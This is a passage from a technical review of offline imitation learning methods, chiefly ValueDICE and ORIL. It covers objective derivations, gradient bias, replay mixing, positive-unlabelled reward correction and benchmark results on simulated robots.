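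The second expectation still requires samples from $d_\pi$. To remove it, Kostrikov and colleagues borrow a change of variables from DualDICE, an earlier method for estimating occupancy ratios. They write $x$ in terms of another function, $\nu$:

$$x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[\nu(s',a')\big].$$

The subtracted part is what reinforcement learning calls the Bellman operator, with the reward set to zero. It is the discounted average of $\nu$ one step later, when the learner chooses the next action. Averaging $x$ over the learner's occupancy now gives a sum in which almost everything cancels:

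$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\nu_0-\gamma\nu_1)+\gamma(\nu_1-\gamma\nu_2)+\gamma^2(\nu_2-\gamma\nu_3)+\dots\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nu_0].$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the value of $\nu$ at step $t$. Only the starting step survives this telescoping. A log contains starting states, and the learner's first action in each of them comes from querying the policy, without running it. The full objective is

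$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\log\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\;a_0\sim\pi}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

In practice, Kostrikov and colleagues treat every state in an expert trajectory as a possible starting state, because an expert should perform well from any of them. Otherwise, discounting would give later steps almost no weight.

ValueDICE does not fit an explicit reward. At its optimum, $\nu(s,a)$ is the discounted sum of future log-ratios $\log(d_\pi/d_E)$, and the policy learns to choose actions that make it small. This $\nu$ is the value function that GAIL would have to learn from its discriminator's rewards. ValueDICE is still adversarial, because $\nu$ minimises the objective that the policy maximises. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) points out that the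 ratios behind $\nu$ are valid only for the current policy, so a large policy update can make them wrong, and the step size may need careful tuning. The paper's offline variant adds a penalty for moving away from the policy for which the ratios were estimated, and it outperformed both ValueDICE and behaviour cloning in the paper's simulated robot tests.

### Every expert sample counts equally

The expert term does not depend on the quality of the demonstrations. If a user supplies the unlabelled set as expert data, $d_E$ becomes the mixture, and the optimum of the running example is 41% A, by the same averaging argument as for GAIL. This error comes from the target, so the numerical repairs below do not fix it.

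### Two sources of bias in the gradients

Neural networks train on small random batches of data, which is harmless if the batch gradients average to the gradient on the full data. ValueDICE's expert term does not meet this condition, as Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge, because it takes the logarithm of an expectation, and the logarithm of an average does not equal the average of the logarithms.

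In the running example, the gradient of the expert term at the correct $x$ puts weights of 0.41 on A and 0.59 on B. These weights exactly balance the learner's own frequencies in the other term, so $x$ does not move. With a batch of one recording, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the average weights become the expert's raw frequencies, 0.90 and 0.10. These no longer balance the learner's frequencies, so $x$ keeps moving away from the correct values. Larger batches reduce the error, but even with ten recordings, about 35% of batches contain no example of B, the action that most needs correcting.

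Random transitions cause a separate bias. The exponent contains the average of $\nu$ over possible next states, but the data normally contain only one next state for each recorded state-action pair. Suppose $\nu$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2 at the next state, and $\gamma$ is close to 1. The correct factor is $e^{-1}=0.37$, but using one sampled next state gives either 1 or 0.14, with an average of 0.57. Larger batches do not help, because each pair still has only one next state. Sampling the learner's next action has a similar effect, but the algorithm can draw any number of actions to reduce it.

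Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, conclude that the objective is unbiased only with deterministic transitions and infinite expert data, a restriction that GAIL does not have. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a standard correction for the logarithm had a negligible effect, and that a single next state was enough for good performance on their benchmarks. But those benchmarks have almost deterministic transitions, so the results are weak evidence about tasks with random transitions. The same limitation applies to Chang and colleagues' comparison on five simulated control tasks, in which their method, AILBoost, clearly beat ValueDICE.

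Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) object in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* that the telescoping assumes a run never ends. If a run stops after $T$ steps, a term proportional to $\gamma^T\nu_T$ remains. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps but 0.61 after 50, so the error matters mainly when a run ends early because the body falls over. ValueDICE marks the end of a run with an absorbing state, but Sun and colleagues argue that this does not remove the error, because $\nu$ can still be non-zero there.

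SoftDICE replaces ValueDICE's KL divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The formula for this distance compares a function's averages under the two distributions, with no logarithm or exponential, so gradients estimated from batches are unbiased. SoftDICE also corrects for the ends of runs and adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. With a single expert trajectory and no interaction, it reached expert performance on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. ValueDICE's performance fell sharply on Ant and HalfCheetah as training continued, and neither method matched the expert on Walker2d.

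Sun and colleagues suggest that biased gradients may have caused ValueDICE's decline, but their ablation on Ant complicates this explanation. SoftDICE's performance dropped in a similar way without the randomness bonus, even though its gradients were free of the bias. Adding the bonus to ValueDICE did not prevent its decline either, so removing the bias and adding the bonus both seem to have been necessary. The experiment does not show how much of the decline came from bias alone.

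### The replay term

The objective so far contains only expert transitions and starting states. Kostrikov and colleagues add other data through a replay buffer, a store of the transitions that the learner has experienced in the environment. If $d_R$ is the distribution of the buffer and $\alpha$ is its weight, the new objective minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big((1-\alpha)d_\pi+\alpha d_R\,\big\|\,(1-\alpha)d_E+\alpha d_R\big).$$

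The same extra data appears on both sides. Adding it only to the expert set would change just the right-hand side and contaminate the target, while using it only as negative examples would change just the left. Including it on both sides helps by training $\nu$ at states outside the demonstrations, where the learner may have to return to the expert's path.

Nothing in the formula requires the extra data to come from the learner, so a user with a fixed log could put the unlabelled set in place of the buffer. An expert recording hidden in that set would then count neither for nor against the behaviour it shows. The unlabelled set would supply information about how the environment moves, and the expert set alone would define good behaviour. The price is a weaker signal. With the unlabelled set as $d_R$ and a learner that picks A 41% of the time, the best $x$ becomes

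$$x(A)=\log\frac{0.41}{(1-\alpha)\,0.9+\alpha\,0.41},$$

and similarly for B. The last column of this table gives the rate at which the mixed divergence falls as the learner's share of A rises, including the factor $1-\alpha$ that multiplies the learner's part.

| Weight α of the extra data | $x$ for A | $x$ for B | Pull towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.79 | 1.77 | 2.56 |
| 0.1 | −0.73 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
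| 0.5 | −0.47 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

At $\alpha=0.9$ the pull is less than a hundredth of its original strength. An optimiser can scale up a small gradient, but it also scales up the sampling noise. IC-GAIL suffers from similar dilution when the expert fraction is small. Kostrikov and colleagues use $\alpha=0.1$, which keeps most of the signal but gives the extra data little influence. That is reasonable for a regulariser, but less attractive when the policy is supposed to learn mostly from an unlabelled set a hundred times as large as the expert set.

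### Does the term change the problem?

Kostrikov and colleagues state that the optimal policy is the same for every $\alpha$ below 1. This follows from the formula, because a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, and subtracting $\alpha d_R$ from both leaves $d_\pi=d_E$. At $\alpha=1$ the objective no longer depends on the learner's policy, so every policy is optimal.

Sun and colleagues disagree. They use the convexity of the KL divergence to show that

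$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{mixed})\le(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_E),$$

and conclude that minimising the mixed version does not guarantee recovery of the expert. The inequality is correct, but the conclusion does not follow for an exact solution, because both divergences reach zero at the same policy and nowhere else.

Their objection does hold when the learner cannot match the expert exactly. In the running example, suppose the learner can choose only between a policy that picks A 82% of the time and one that picks it 97% of the time. The original divergence from the expert's 90% is 0.029 for the first and 0.037 for the second, so the 82% policy ranks higher. With $\alpha=0.5$, the mixed divergences are 0.0035 and 0.0028, so the 97% policy now ranks higher, although a policy that matched the expert exactly would still rank first.

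Real learners are usually in this position, because a network may be unable to represent the expert, training stops early, and the state-action frequencies in a few trajectories may not correspond to any policy. A low value of the mixed objective is also weak evidence of success. With $\alpha=0.9$, the policy that picks A 41% of the time has a mixed divergence of only 0.005, although it takes the wrong action more often than the right one.

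Later methods such as ReCOIL still mix data into both sides. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* introduces ReDICE, a DICE method whose mixture objective keeps the goal of matching the expert without assuming that the unlabelled set contains every pair the expert visits (coverage). ReDICE outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and a maritime navigation task.

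### Experiments with few demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues first tested ValueDICE on a ring of states in which the learner can step clockwise or anticlockwise. The expert data covered only states 0, 1 and 2. ValueDICE learned to head for states 1 and 2 from anywhere on the ring and then alternate between them, which came close to the expert's occupancy. Behaviour cloning has no basis for choosing an action in states missing from the data. When the expert acted at random, they could compute the true divergence, and it fell during training as the theory predicts.

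The next experiments used MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Hopper, Walker2d and the other bodies. The main competitor was Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), which saves environment steps by training GAIL's discriminator on the learner's whole history instead of its current behaviour. With one expert trajectory, ValueDICE did as well as DAC or better on every task except Walker2d, where it was slightly worse, while behaviour cloning usually failed to match the expert. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE still learned faster than DAC, but cloning matched the expert too. In another test, with one trajectory, no environment interaction and no replay term, ValueDICE again beat cloning.

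The last result is the most relevant to a fixed log, and later theory made it look surprising. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) first proved that no method can do much better than cloning in the worst case when the expert set is the only data.

### When ValueDICE reduces to cloning

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) try to explain the discrepancy in *Rethinking ValueDICE*. Without interaction or extra data, the objective evaluates the policy only at states that the expert visited. It gives no guidance elsewhere, so matching occupancies can no longer correct drift, which is its main advantage over cloning.

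Their formal result is narrower than this argument. For problems with finitely many states and $\gamma=0$, they prove that the cloning solution, which copies the expert's action frequencies in each visited state, is one of ValueDICE's optimal solutions. They could not extend the proof to $\gamma>0$, so they prove a related result for a method that matches occupancies by the sum of absolute differences. With one expert trajectory and a fixed number of steps, cloning is that method's only optimum on the states the trajectory visits. For ValueDICE with its usual $\gamma=0.99$, there is therefore only a well-supported conjecture for the reduction to cloning, which does not apply when a replay term adds other transitions.

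In Li and colleagues' experiments, much of ValueDICE's apparent advantage over cloning came from regularisation. Cloning performed well early in training and then declined, a sign of overfitting to the single trajectory. When they added a small amount of weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, cloning matched ValueDICE and came close to the expert's performance. ValueDICE already had a regulariser and performed poorly without it. With $\gamma$ set to zero, which removes all planning ahead, ValueDICE could still beat unregularised cloning.

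The design of the cloning baseline also affects the results. Kostrikov and colleagues gave it the same regulariser as ValueDICE's policy, but their cloned policy also learned how much its actions should vary. Li and colleagues used a deterministic policy after finding that learning the variation in the same network hurt cloning considerably. This may explain why cloning almost matched the expert in Li and colleagues' experiments but failed on every task in the SoftDICE comparison, which also used one trajectory.

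One trajectory is enough for cloning because MuJoCo's transitions are almost deterministic and its runs start from nearly the same position. A learner that copies a complete trajectory accurately stays on it, so its errors have little chance to compound.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only one transition in twenty from ten expert trajectories and letting both ValueDICE and DAC interact with the environment. ValueDICE failed, while DAC still worked. They attribute the failure to unstable training, because ValueDICE lacks a target network, a slowly changing copy of the value function that DAC uses to keep its estimates from diverging. They did not test ValueDICE with a target network, so this remains a hypothesis.

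The result matters for mixed data because an obvious fix is to score each recorded pair and train ValueDICE only on the good ones. Such a filter leaves scattered transitions much like those in the subsampled test, so ValueDICE could train badly on them even if the filter removes the suboptimal behaviour from the target.

### Different experts and mixed data

In *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether ValueDICE's performance depends on which expert supplied the demonstrations. They used HalfCheetah demonstrations from four experts, each trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm (TRPO, SAC, DDPG or TD3), and gave the learner 20 trajectories from one expert at a time. ValueDICE learned quickly from the TRPO demonstrations, which came from ValueDICE's public code repository, and did worse with the others. On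 DDPG demonstrations it improved at first, then levelled off after 50,000 steps and never matched the expert's performance. D2-Imitation, which sorts the learner's experience into expert-like and other transitions and gives them fixed rewards of 1 and 0, was more consistent.

The density ratio may explain part of the difficulty. DDPG and TD3 produce deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A learner with any randomness therefore visits state-action pairs that the expert never does, and the ratio $d_\pi/d_E$ has no finite value there. Determinism cannot be the whole explanation, though, because ValueDICE also struggled with SAC's policies, which are stochastic. All four sources were trained experts, and ValueDICE never had to learn from a mixture of them, so these tests measure sensitivity to the style of the demonstrations, not to contamination.

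There appears to be no published experiment that adds a known share of bad behaviour to ValueDICE's expert set, or that varies $\alpha$ on a fixed log of mixed quality. The closest is a comparison by Liu, He and colleagues (2023), in *CEIL*, which gave each method 20 expert trajectories and a D4RL dataset without rewards. ValueDICE's normalised returns were:

| Simulated body | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
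|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 73.8 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Walker2d | 24.6 | 26.4 | 44.1 |
| Ant | 79.1 | 82.4 | 75.2 |

ValueDICE averaged 45.6. Three methods designed to use an unlabelled set had higher averages, with ORIL at 52.0, SMODICE at 61.3 and DemoDICE at 62.9. But ValueDICE beat all three by wide margins on Hopper with the medium and medium-replay sets.

These scores are poor evidence that mixed data harms ValueDICE. If the quality of the extra data explained the results, the medium-expert set should have helped most, since half of it is expert behaviour, but it gave the lowest score on Hopper and Ant. On HalfCheetah, the method failed with all three sets. The demonstrations there came from a SAC policy, and ValueDICE had already performed poorly on SAC demonstrations for HalfCheetah in D2-Imitation's tests, without any suboptimal data. Sun and colleagues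 observed that SAC's actions on HalfCheetah lie mostly at the limits of the motors' force, which may be hard for a standard policy network to reproduce. The comparison also lacks a ValueDICE run on the expert trajectories alone, which would separate the effect of the D4RL data from that of the demonstrations.

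## ORIL: expert behaviour counted as a negative example

Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL) gives the unlabelled set a much larger role than ValueDICE does. Żołna and colleagues designed it for robotics groups that have a few good demonstrations and thousands of logged runs from human operators, scripted controllers and earlier agents. ORIL learns a reward by comparing the two sets, then trains a policy to maximise it. Because ORIL maximises a reward instead of matching the logged behaviour, the averaging argument about GAIL's limits on mixed demonstrations does not apply. ORIL's weak point is the classifier that produces the reward, which in the simplest version treats every unlabelled state as a negative example, including states from successful runs.

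### From a log to a policy in three steps

ORIL first fits a reward model $R(s)$, with outputs between 0 and 1, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log R(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-R(s))],$$

where $E$ is the expert set and $U$ the unlabelled set. This is GAIL's discriminator objective with the log in place of the learner's fresh behaviour. ORIL then runs the model over every state in both sets and records the outputs as rewards. Finally, it trains a policy on the labelled data with offline reinforcement learning.

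The model takes only states as input, so ORIL assigns each action the score of the state that follows it. In the running example, A and B therefore stand for the states that the two actions lead to.

The last step uses an algorithm from *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), or CRR for short. CRR trains a critic $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the future reward after an action, and uses it to decide which recordings to clone. For each recorded pair, it samples an action $a'$ from the current policy and minimises

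$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s,a)>Q(s,a')\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the critic rates the recorded action above the policy's own choice and 0 otherwise. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes CRR as a smarter form of cloning that keeps the best actions and discards the bad ones. The paper also gives a smoother version, in which a recorded action's weight grows exponentially with its advantage.

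The policy copies only actions from the log, so it is less likely to choose unfamiliar actions whose values the critic misestimates. This seems to matter a great deal, because returns were close to zero when Żołna and colleagues applied an off-policy version of GAIL directly to the fixed data, without CRR.

The running example has only one decision, so any reward that scores A above B leads CRR to the same policy. CRR clones some recordings of A and none of B, so the policy learns to always choose A and earns an average reward of 1, compared with the expert's 0.9.

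### A correct ranking on a compressed scale

With unlimited data and equal weight on the two sets, the best reward model is the usual discriminator, $R=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_U)$. It gives A a reward of $0.9/(0.9+0.41)=0.69$ and B $0.1/(0.1+0.59)=0.14$. If the negatives had come only from the poor policy, the rewards would have been 0.82 and 0.11. The expert recordings hidden among the negatives therefore narrow the gap, but A still scores higher than B.

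The unlabelled density is $\rho_U=\eta\rho_E+(1-\eta)\rho_{\text{poor}}$, so the more typical a state is of the expert relative to the poor policy, the higher its ratio $\rho_E/\rho_U$. But this ratio cannot exceed $1/\eta$, because a share $\eta$ of the unlabelled set is expert behaviour. The reward is therefore at most $1/(1+\eta)$. A state that only the expert reaches gets a reward of 0.77 when 30% of the unlabelled set is expert behaviour, and 0.67 when 50% is.

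A reward that ranks states correctly can still produce the wrong policy, because reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a series of decisions. Suppose one plan reaches a single A state, after which the run ends, while another passes through six B states. Under the naive reward, the first plan earns 0.69 and the second earns more than 0.8, so reinforcement learning selects the second, which never reaches A. If B scored 0.05 instead of 0.14, the second plan would earn only 0.3. This problem can arise in tasks such as Hopper and Walker2d, where a run ends when the body falls.

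The scale also matters when all runs have the same length. Suppose a third kind of state, C, is equally common in both sets. The naive reward for C is 0.5, and a policy that alternates between A and B averages only 0.42, so staying in C looks better. Multiplying the density ratio by the expert fraction, 0.3, gives the probability that a recording came from the expert. On this scale, C scores 0.30 and the alternating policy averages 0.35, so alternating looks better, even though both scales rank the states A, C, B. Neither scale is the task's true reward, so neither preference is guaranteed to be right. But the naive scale undervalues the most expert-like states because it levels off near its maximum.

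A small expert set causes a worse problem because the classifier can memorise it. In continuous tasks almost no state occurs twice, so the classifier can then score every unlabelled state 0. In the running example, the 30 expert recordings among the 100 unlabelled ones would score 0, the same as the 70 from the poor policy. The classifier has learned which set a recording came from, and its scores no longer rank the unlabelled recordings.

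In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured how much false negatives hurt GAIL. GAIL's negatives come from the learner, so false negatives become more common as the learner improves. The researchers tested this in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as going to a yellow key. They used the true reward only to remove the learner's successful episodes from the discriminator's negatives. On one task, with a sixty-fourth of the demonstrations that behavioural cloning needed to solve it, this change alone raised GAIL's success rate from 52.3% to 99.5%.

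On a harder task, placing one object next to another, the same filter raised the success rate only from 26.9% to 66.7%. Another method reached 98.2% without the true reward. It made negatives by pairing the learner's episodes with the wrong instructions, and added a second classifier to recognise finished episodes. False negatives therefore accounted for much of GAIL's poor performance on that task, but not all of it.

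### Subtracting the hidden positives

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning offers a correction that needs no labelled negatives. If the expert fraction is $\eta$, the unlabelled density is $\rho_U=\eta\rho_E+(1-\eta)\rho_N$, where $\rho_N$ is the density of the true negatives. Rearranging gives

$$(1-\eta)\,\rho_N=\rho_U-\eta\,\rho_E.$$

The loss on negatives is an average over $\rho_N$, so it equals the loss on the unlabelled set minus $\eta$ times the loss that the expert set would incur if its states were negatives. Substituting this into the ordinary classification loss, with weight $\eta$ on positives and $1-\eta$ on negatives, gives

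$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log R]+\mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-R)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-R)].$$

Each state contributes $-\eta\rho_E\log R-(\rho_U-\eta\rho_E)\log(1-R)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $R^*=\eta\rho_E/\rho_U$, which is $0.27/0.41=0.66$ for A and $0.03/0.59=0.05$ for B. These values equal the confidences that annotators must supply for Wu and colleagues' method, because both are the probability that a recording came from the expert. PU learning gets them from the expert set and one number, $\eta$.

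The correction identifies where a recording came from, which is not quite the same as how good it is. Żołna and colleagues describe the positives as states that indicate success, but the formula counts the expert's 3 wrong actions as positive and the poor policy's 14 right ones as negative, which is why A scores 0.66 instead of 1.

Nobody with a real log knows $\eta$, so the algorithm must assume a value. Here is what different assumptions do in the running example, where the true fraction is 0.3:

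| Assumed expert fraction | Weight on A as a negative | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | −0.04 | no minimum: goes to 1 | 0.08 |

Guessing too low shrinks both scores in proportion and keeps their order, but a guess far enough above the true value leaves the loss with no lower bound. With a guess of 0.5, the correction subtracts 0.45 of A from an unlabelled set that contains only 0.41, which leaves a weight of −0.04. The loss on A is then $-0.45\log R+0.04\log(1-R)$. The second term falls without limit as $R$ approaches 1, so an optimiser can keep lowering the loss without learning anything useful.

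The loss can fall without limit even when the assumed fraction is exactly right. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) traces this to flexible models and finite samples. If an expert state that the network has memorised does not appear in the unlabelled sample, nothing offsets its negative weight of $-\eta$. In a test on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images, the standard estimator's training loss went below zero while its error on new images rose.

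Their remedy uses the fact that a loss on real negatives can never be below zero. They put a floor under that part of the estimate:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log R]+\max\big\{0,\;\mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-R)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-R)]\big\}.$$

This non-negative estimator stopped the overfitting in their tests, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on it. But it does not correct for a badly wrong assumed fraction. With an assumed fraction of 0.5 in the running example, the new loss no longer falls without limit, but training can still bring it towards its minimum of zero by pushing the scores of both A and B towards 1, as long as A's score gets there much faster. The best classifier under this loss therefore labels everything as expert.

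Kiryo and colleagues also tested their estimator with assumed fractions up to 20% too low or too high. Guessing low usually hurt more, and on a set of colour photographs, guessing 20% too high gave the best result. They think this is because a larger assumed fraction moves the method further from the version that overfits. In LEOS-IL, guessing high hurt more because it put bad recordings among the positives. Whether to guess high or low therefore depends on how the algorithm uses the fraction, and the tests did not cover guesses that are wrong by a factor of two or three.

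Xu and Denil applied the non-negative estimator to adversarial imitation in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2020). They argue that GAIL should treat the learner's behaviour as unlabelled, since some of it is successful, and they run the PU loss on a growing store of its experience. On a simulated walking task, the change made no difference. On a lifting task with camera images, their method learned much faster than GAIL and came close to the expert. It also clearly beat GAIL on block stacking, though its performance eventually declined.

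Xu and Denil also tested the classifiers on held-out expert demonstrations. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator marked fewer and fewer of them as successful, which is direct evidence that it had memorised its training set. The PU version kept marking them all as successful. When they varied the assumed fraction on the lifting task, the classifier labelled everything a failure at low values and everything a success at high values, much as in the running example. A value of 0.5 worked best. The true fraction rises as the learner improves, so no fixed value can be right throughout training, and they left choosing an adaptive value to later work.

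ORIL assumes an expert fraction of 0.5 on every task. The true fraction in a fixed log does stay constant during training, but 0.5 is probably far too high for many of ORIL's datasets. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) points out that ORIL also uses the version of the loss without the floor. That loss can in principle fall without limit, so ORIL must restrain the classifier in other ways.

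### Keeping the classifier from recognising the source

Żołna and colleagues use data augmentation and a split training set in every version of ORIL that learns a reward. Augmentation randomly alters the inputs during training, for example by cropping or flipping camera images, so the network rarely receives exactly the same expert state twice, which makes expert states harder to memorise.

Because the data is fixed, ORIL has to score the same recordings that it used as negatives, and a reward model that has memorised them as negatives will score them near 0 whatever they show. ORIL therefore trains the reward model on one half of the unlabelled set and the policy on all of it. In the running example, the reward model would not have been trained on about 15 of the 30 hidden expert recordings, but it could still memorise the rest as negatives.

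One version of ORIL replaces the PU correction with a constraint from TRAIL, a method Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) developed for GAIL in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They found that discriminators working from camera images tend to rely on details irrelevant to the task. As the learner improves, its behaviour no longer distinguishes it from the expert, so the discriminator must rely more on details such as the positions of irrelevant objects. In one test, the gripper in the expert's recordings had a different colour from the learner's. GAIL's performance got worse even with data augmentation, while TRAIL still learned to lift the block.

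TRAIL needs examples that differ only in irrelevant ways, and the opening moments of a run are a cheap source of them. Neither an expert nor a novice has done anything yet, so a classifier that can tell their first frames apart must be using something other than skill. ORIL applies this to the first ten observations of each run. If the reward model gives the expert openings a higher average score than the unlabelled ones, ORIL subtracts the classification loss on those openings from the main loss:

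$$L(E,U)-\mathbb{1}\big[\bar R(E_{\text{early}})>\bar R(U_{\text{early}})\big]\,L(E_{\text{early}},U_{\text{early}}).$$

The subtraction rewards the model for misclassifying the openings, so it must stop using whatever features separated them. This counters memorisation but leaves the scale compressed, because later states from hidden expert runs still count as negatives. It also assumes that the openings hold no information about quality. If a log's good runs mostly began from easier starting positions, the constraint would push the model to ignore a real difference.

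### Tests on robot arms and simulated bodies

Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on thirteen tasks. In four of them, a simulated robot arm manipulated blocks, with camera images as input and 8,000 recorded runs per task. They counted a 400-step run as successful if the task was in its solved state for at least half the steps. They then added each successful run to the expert set with a probability of one in sixteen, which gave 161 to 298 demonstrations per task.

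The other nine tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as balancing, walking, swimming and handling objects. The top 20% of runs counted as good, and each good run had a 10% chance of becoming a demonstration. Eight of the nine tasks had 30 demonstrations or fewer, and Fish Swim had only one.

In the Control Suite, about 18% of the unlabelled runs were good by the experimenters' own definition, compared with the assumed 50%. The share is less clear for the robot arm. The paper gives the share of successful runs as about 25%, but if there was one demonstration for every sixteen successful runs, it would be 32% to 60%, depending on the task.

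ORIL beat cloning on all four robot arm tasks, whether cloning used only the expert set or all the data. The average returns on two of these tasks show what each part contributed. A perfect run would score just under 400.

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, expert set only | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning, all data | 103 | 210 |
| CRR with flat rewards | 58 | 208 |
| ORIL without PU or TRAIL | 173 | 232 |
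| ORIL with PU | 214 | 257 |
| ORIL with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| CRR with true rewards | 312 | 300 |

Flat rewards give every state in the expert set a 1 and every unlabelled state a 0, as a classifier would if it had memorised its data. On Slide, flat rewards did worse than either kind of cloning. Learning a reward with augmentation and the split raised the score from 58 to 173, and PU learning added another 41 points. The difference between PU and TRAIL on Slide is within the variation between the three training runs of each method. On Stack banana, reward learning and PU learning contributed about equally, and TRAIL did worse than no correction. Żołna and colleagues made PU the default because it did best overall.

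The ORIL paper describes ORIL as coming close to the results of CRR with the true rewards. That is fair for Stack banana, but on Slide ORIL earned only about two-thirds as much as CRR. Something in the learned reward still lowered ORIL's performance a lot on Slide, and the table is not enough to tell whether the cause was false negatives, memorisation or too few demonstrations.

In the Control Suite, ORIL did best on five of the nine tasks, about as well as cloning all the data on three, and worse on one, peg insertion. Cloning only the expert set usually scored below 200 out of 1,000 because the sets were so small. Cloning all the data did much better, so the unlabelled data in these tasks must have been fairly good.

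To test the effect of worse data, Żołna and colleagues doubled the size of four of the datasets by adding runs from low-performing policies. They left the expert sets unchanged.

| Task | ORIL, original data | ORIL, low-quality data added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Turn Hard | 406 | 446 | +10% |
| Fish Swim | 518 | 448 | −13% |
| Humanoid Run | 349 | 254 | −27% |
| Walker Walk | 829 | 836 | +1% |

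Cloning all the data got worse on every task, by 23% on Fish Swim and 37% on Walker Walk. Żołna and colleagues found ORIL significantly more robust than cloning to low-quality data. The results support this, although ORIL's losses on Fish Swim and Humanoid Run were not small.

This tests the effect of bad data more than that of false negatives, because adding only bad runs makes the hidden good ones rarer. If recordings from the poor policy doubled the unlabelled set in the running example, the expert fraction would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and the naive scores would move further apart, from 0.69 and 0.14 to 0.75 and 0.13. ORIL's losses on two tasks must therefore have another cause. One possibility is the assumed fraction, which stayed at 0.5 while the real share of good runs fell to about 9%. Another is that each training batch contained fewer good actions to copy.

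Żołna and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of false negatives in another experiment, where they increased the share of good runs that went into the expert set from 10% to 25% and then to 100%. At 100%, the unlabelled set contained no runs they had counted as good. ORIL's performance stayed about the same. If expert behaviour in the unlabelled set had been doing serious harm, ORIL should have improved, especially as it also had ten times as many demonstrations. So false negatives seem to have done little harm to the full version of ORIL in these Control Suite tasks, but the experiment did not include the version without PU learning, which has no explicit protection against them.

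The amount of unlabelled data had a clearer effect. With 189 demonstrations on the robot arm's insertion task, ORIL kept improving as the number of unlabelled runs grew, and eventually reached the expert's level. Behaviour cloning on all the data improved less with the extra runs and sometimes got worse.

### Which part of ORIL matters most?

ORIL did much worse in some later papers' comparisons. Yan and colleagues found that it often diverged, and they tried to work out why by replacing its parts one at a time with parts of their own method, TAILO. Most of their tests gave the learner a single expert trajectory without its actions. In the main ablation on simulated bodies, the unlabelled set mixed 40 expert trajectories with a million random steps, so about 4% of it was expert data.

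TAILO also trains a classifier with PU learning, but in two rounds. The first round uses a PU loss with a floor to score all the unlabelled trajectories. TAILO then takes the 80% with the lowest average scores as safe negatives and, in the standard setting, trains a new classifier on only those and the expert states. Most hidden expert trajectories should be in the other 20%, so few of them become false negatives. To obtain a policy, TAILO skips reinforcement learning and clones the unlabelled actions, with a weight on each that depends on the scores of the states that come after it in the recording:

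$$W(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma^j\exp\big(\alpha\,r(s_{i+j})\big),\qquad r(s)=\log\frac{c(s)}{1-c(s)},$$

where $c(s)$ is the classifier's output and $\alpha$ is 1.25. An ordinary-looking action gets a large weight if it led to expert-like states later on.

The choice between weighted cloning and reinforcement learning mattered most. All four versions that used reinforcement learning did worse than all four that used weighted cloning, and differed only slightly from one another, even when they had TAILO's better classifier. But this tells us little about ORIL as Żołna and colleagues designed it, because Yan and colleagues replaced its reinforcement learning algorithm, CRR, with TD3. CRR is a kind of weighted cloning, and ORIL's own tests had shown that a learned reward can fail completely without it.

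Yan and colleagues next tested the scale of the reward. ORIL uses the classifier's output directly, while TAILO uses its log-odds. When they used ten times the raw output in TAILO's weights instead, performance dropped clearly, even though the same classifier ranked the states in the same order. The raw output barely distinguishes states near the top of the scale. A state with an output of 0.999 adds only 12% more to the weight than one with 0.99, but with log-odds it adds 18 times as much as the other state. This is good evidence that a correct ranking is not enough, but it comes from weighted behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, the same change of scale made little difference.

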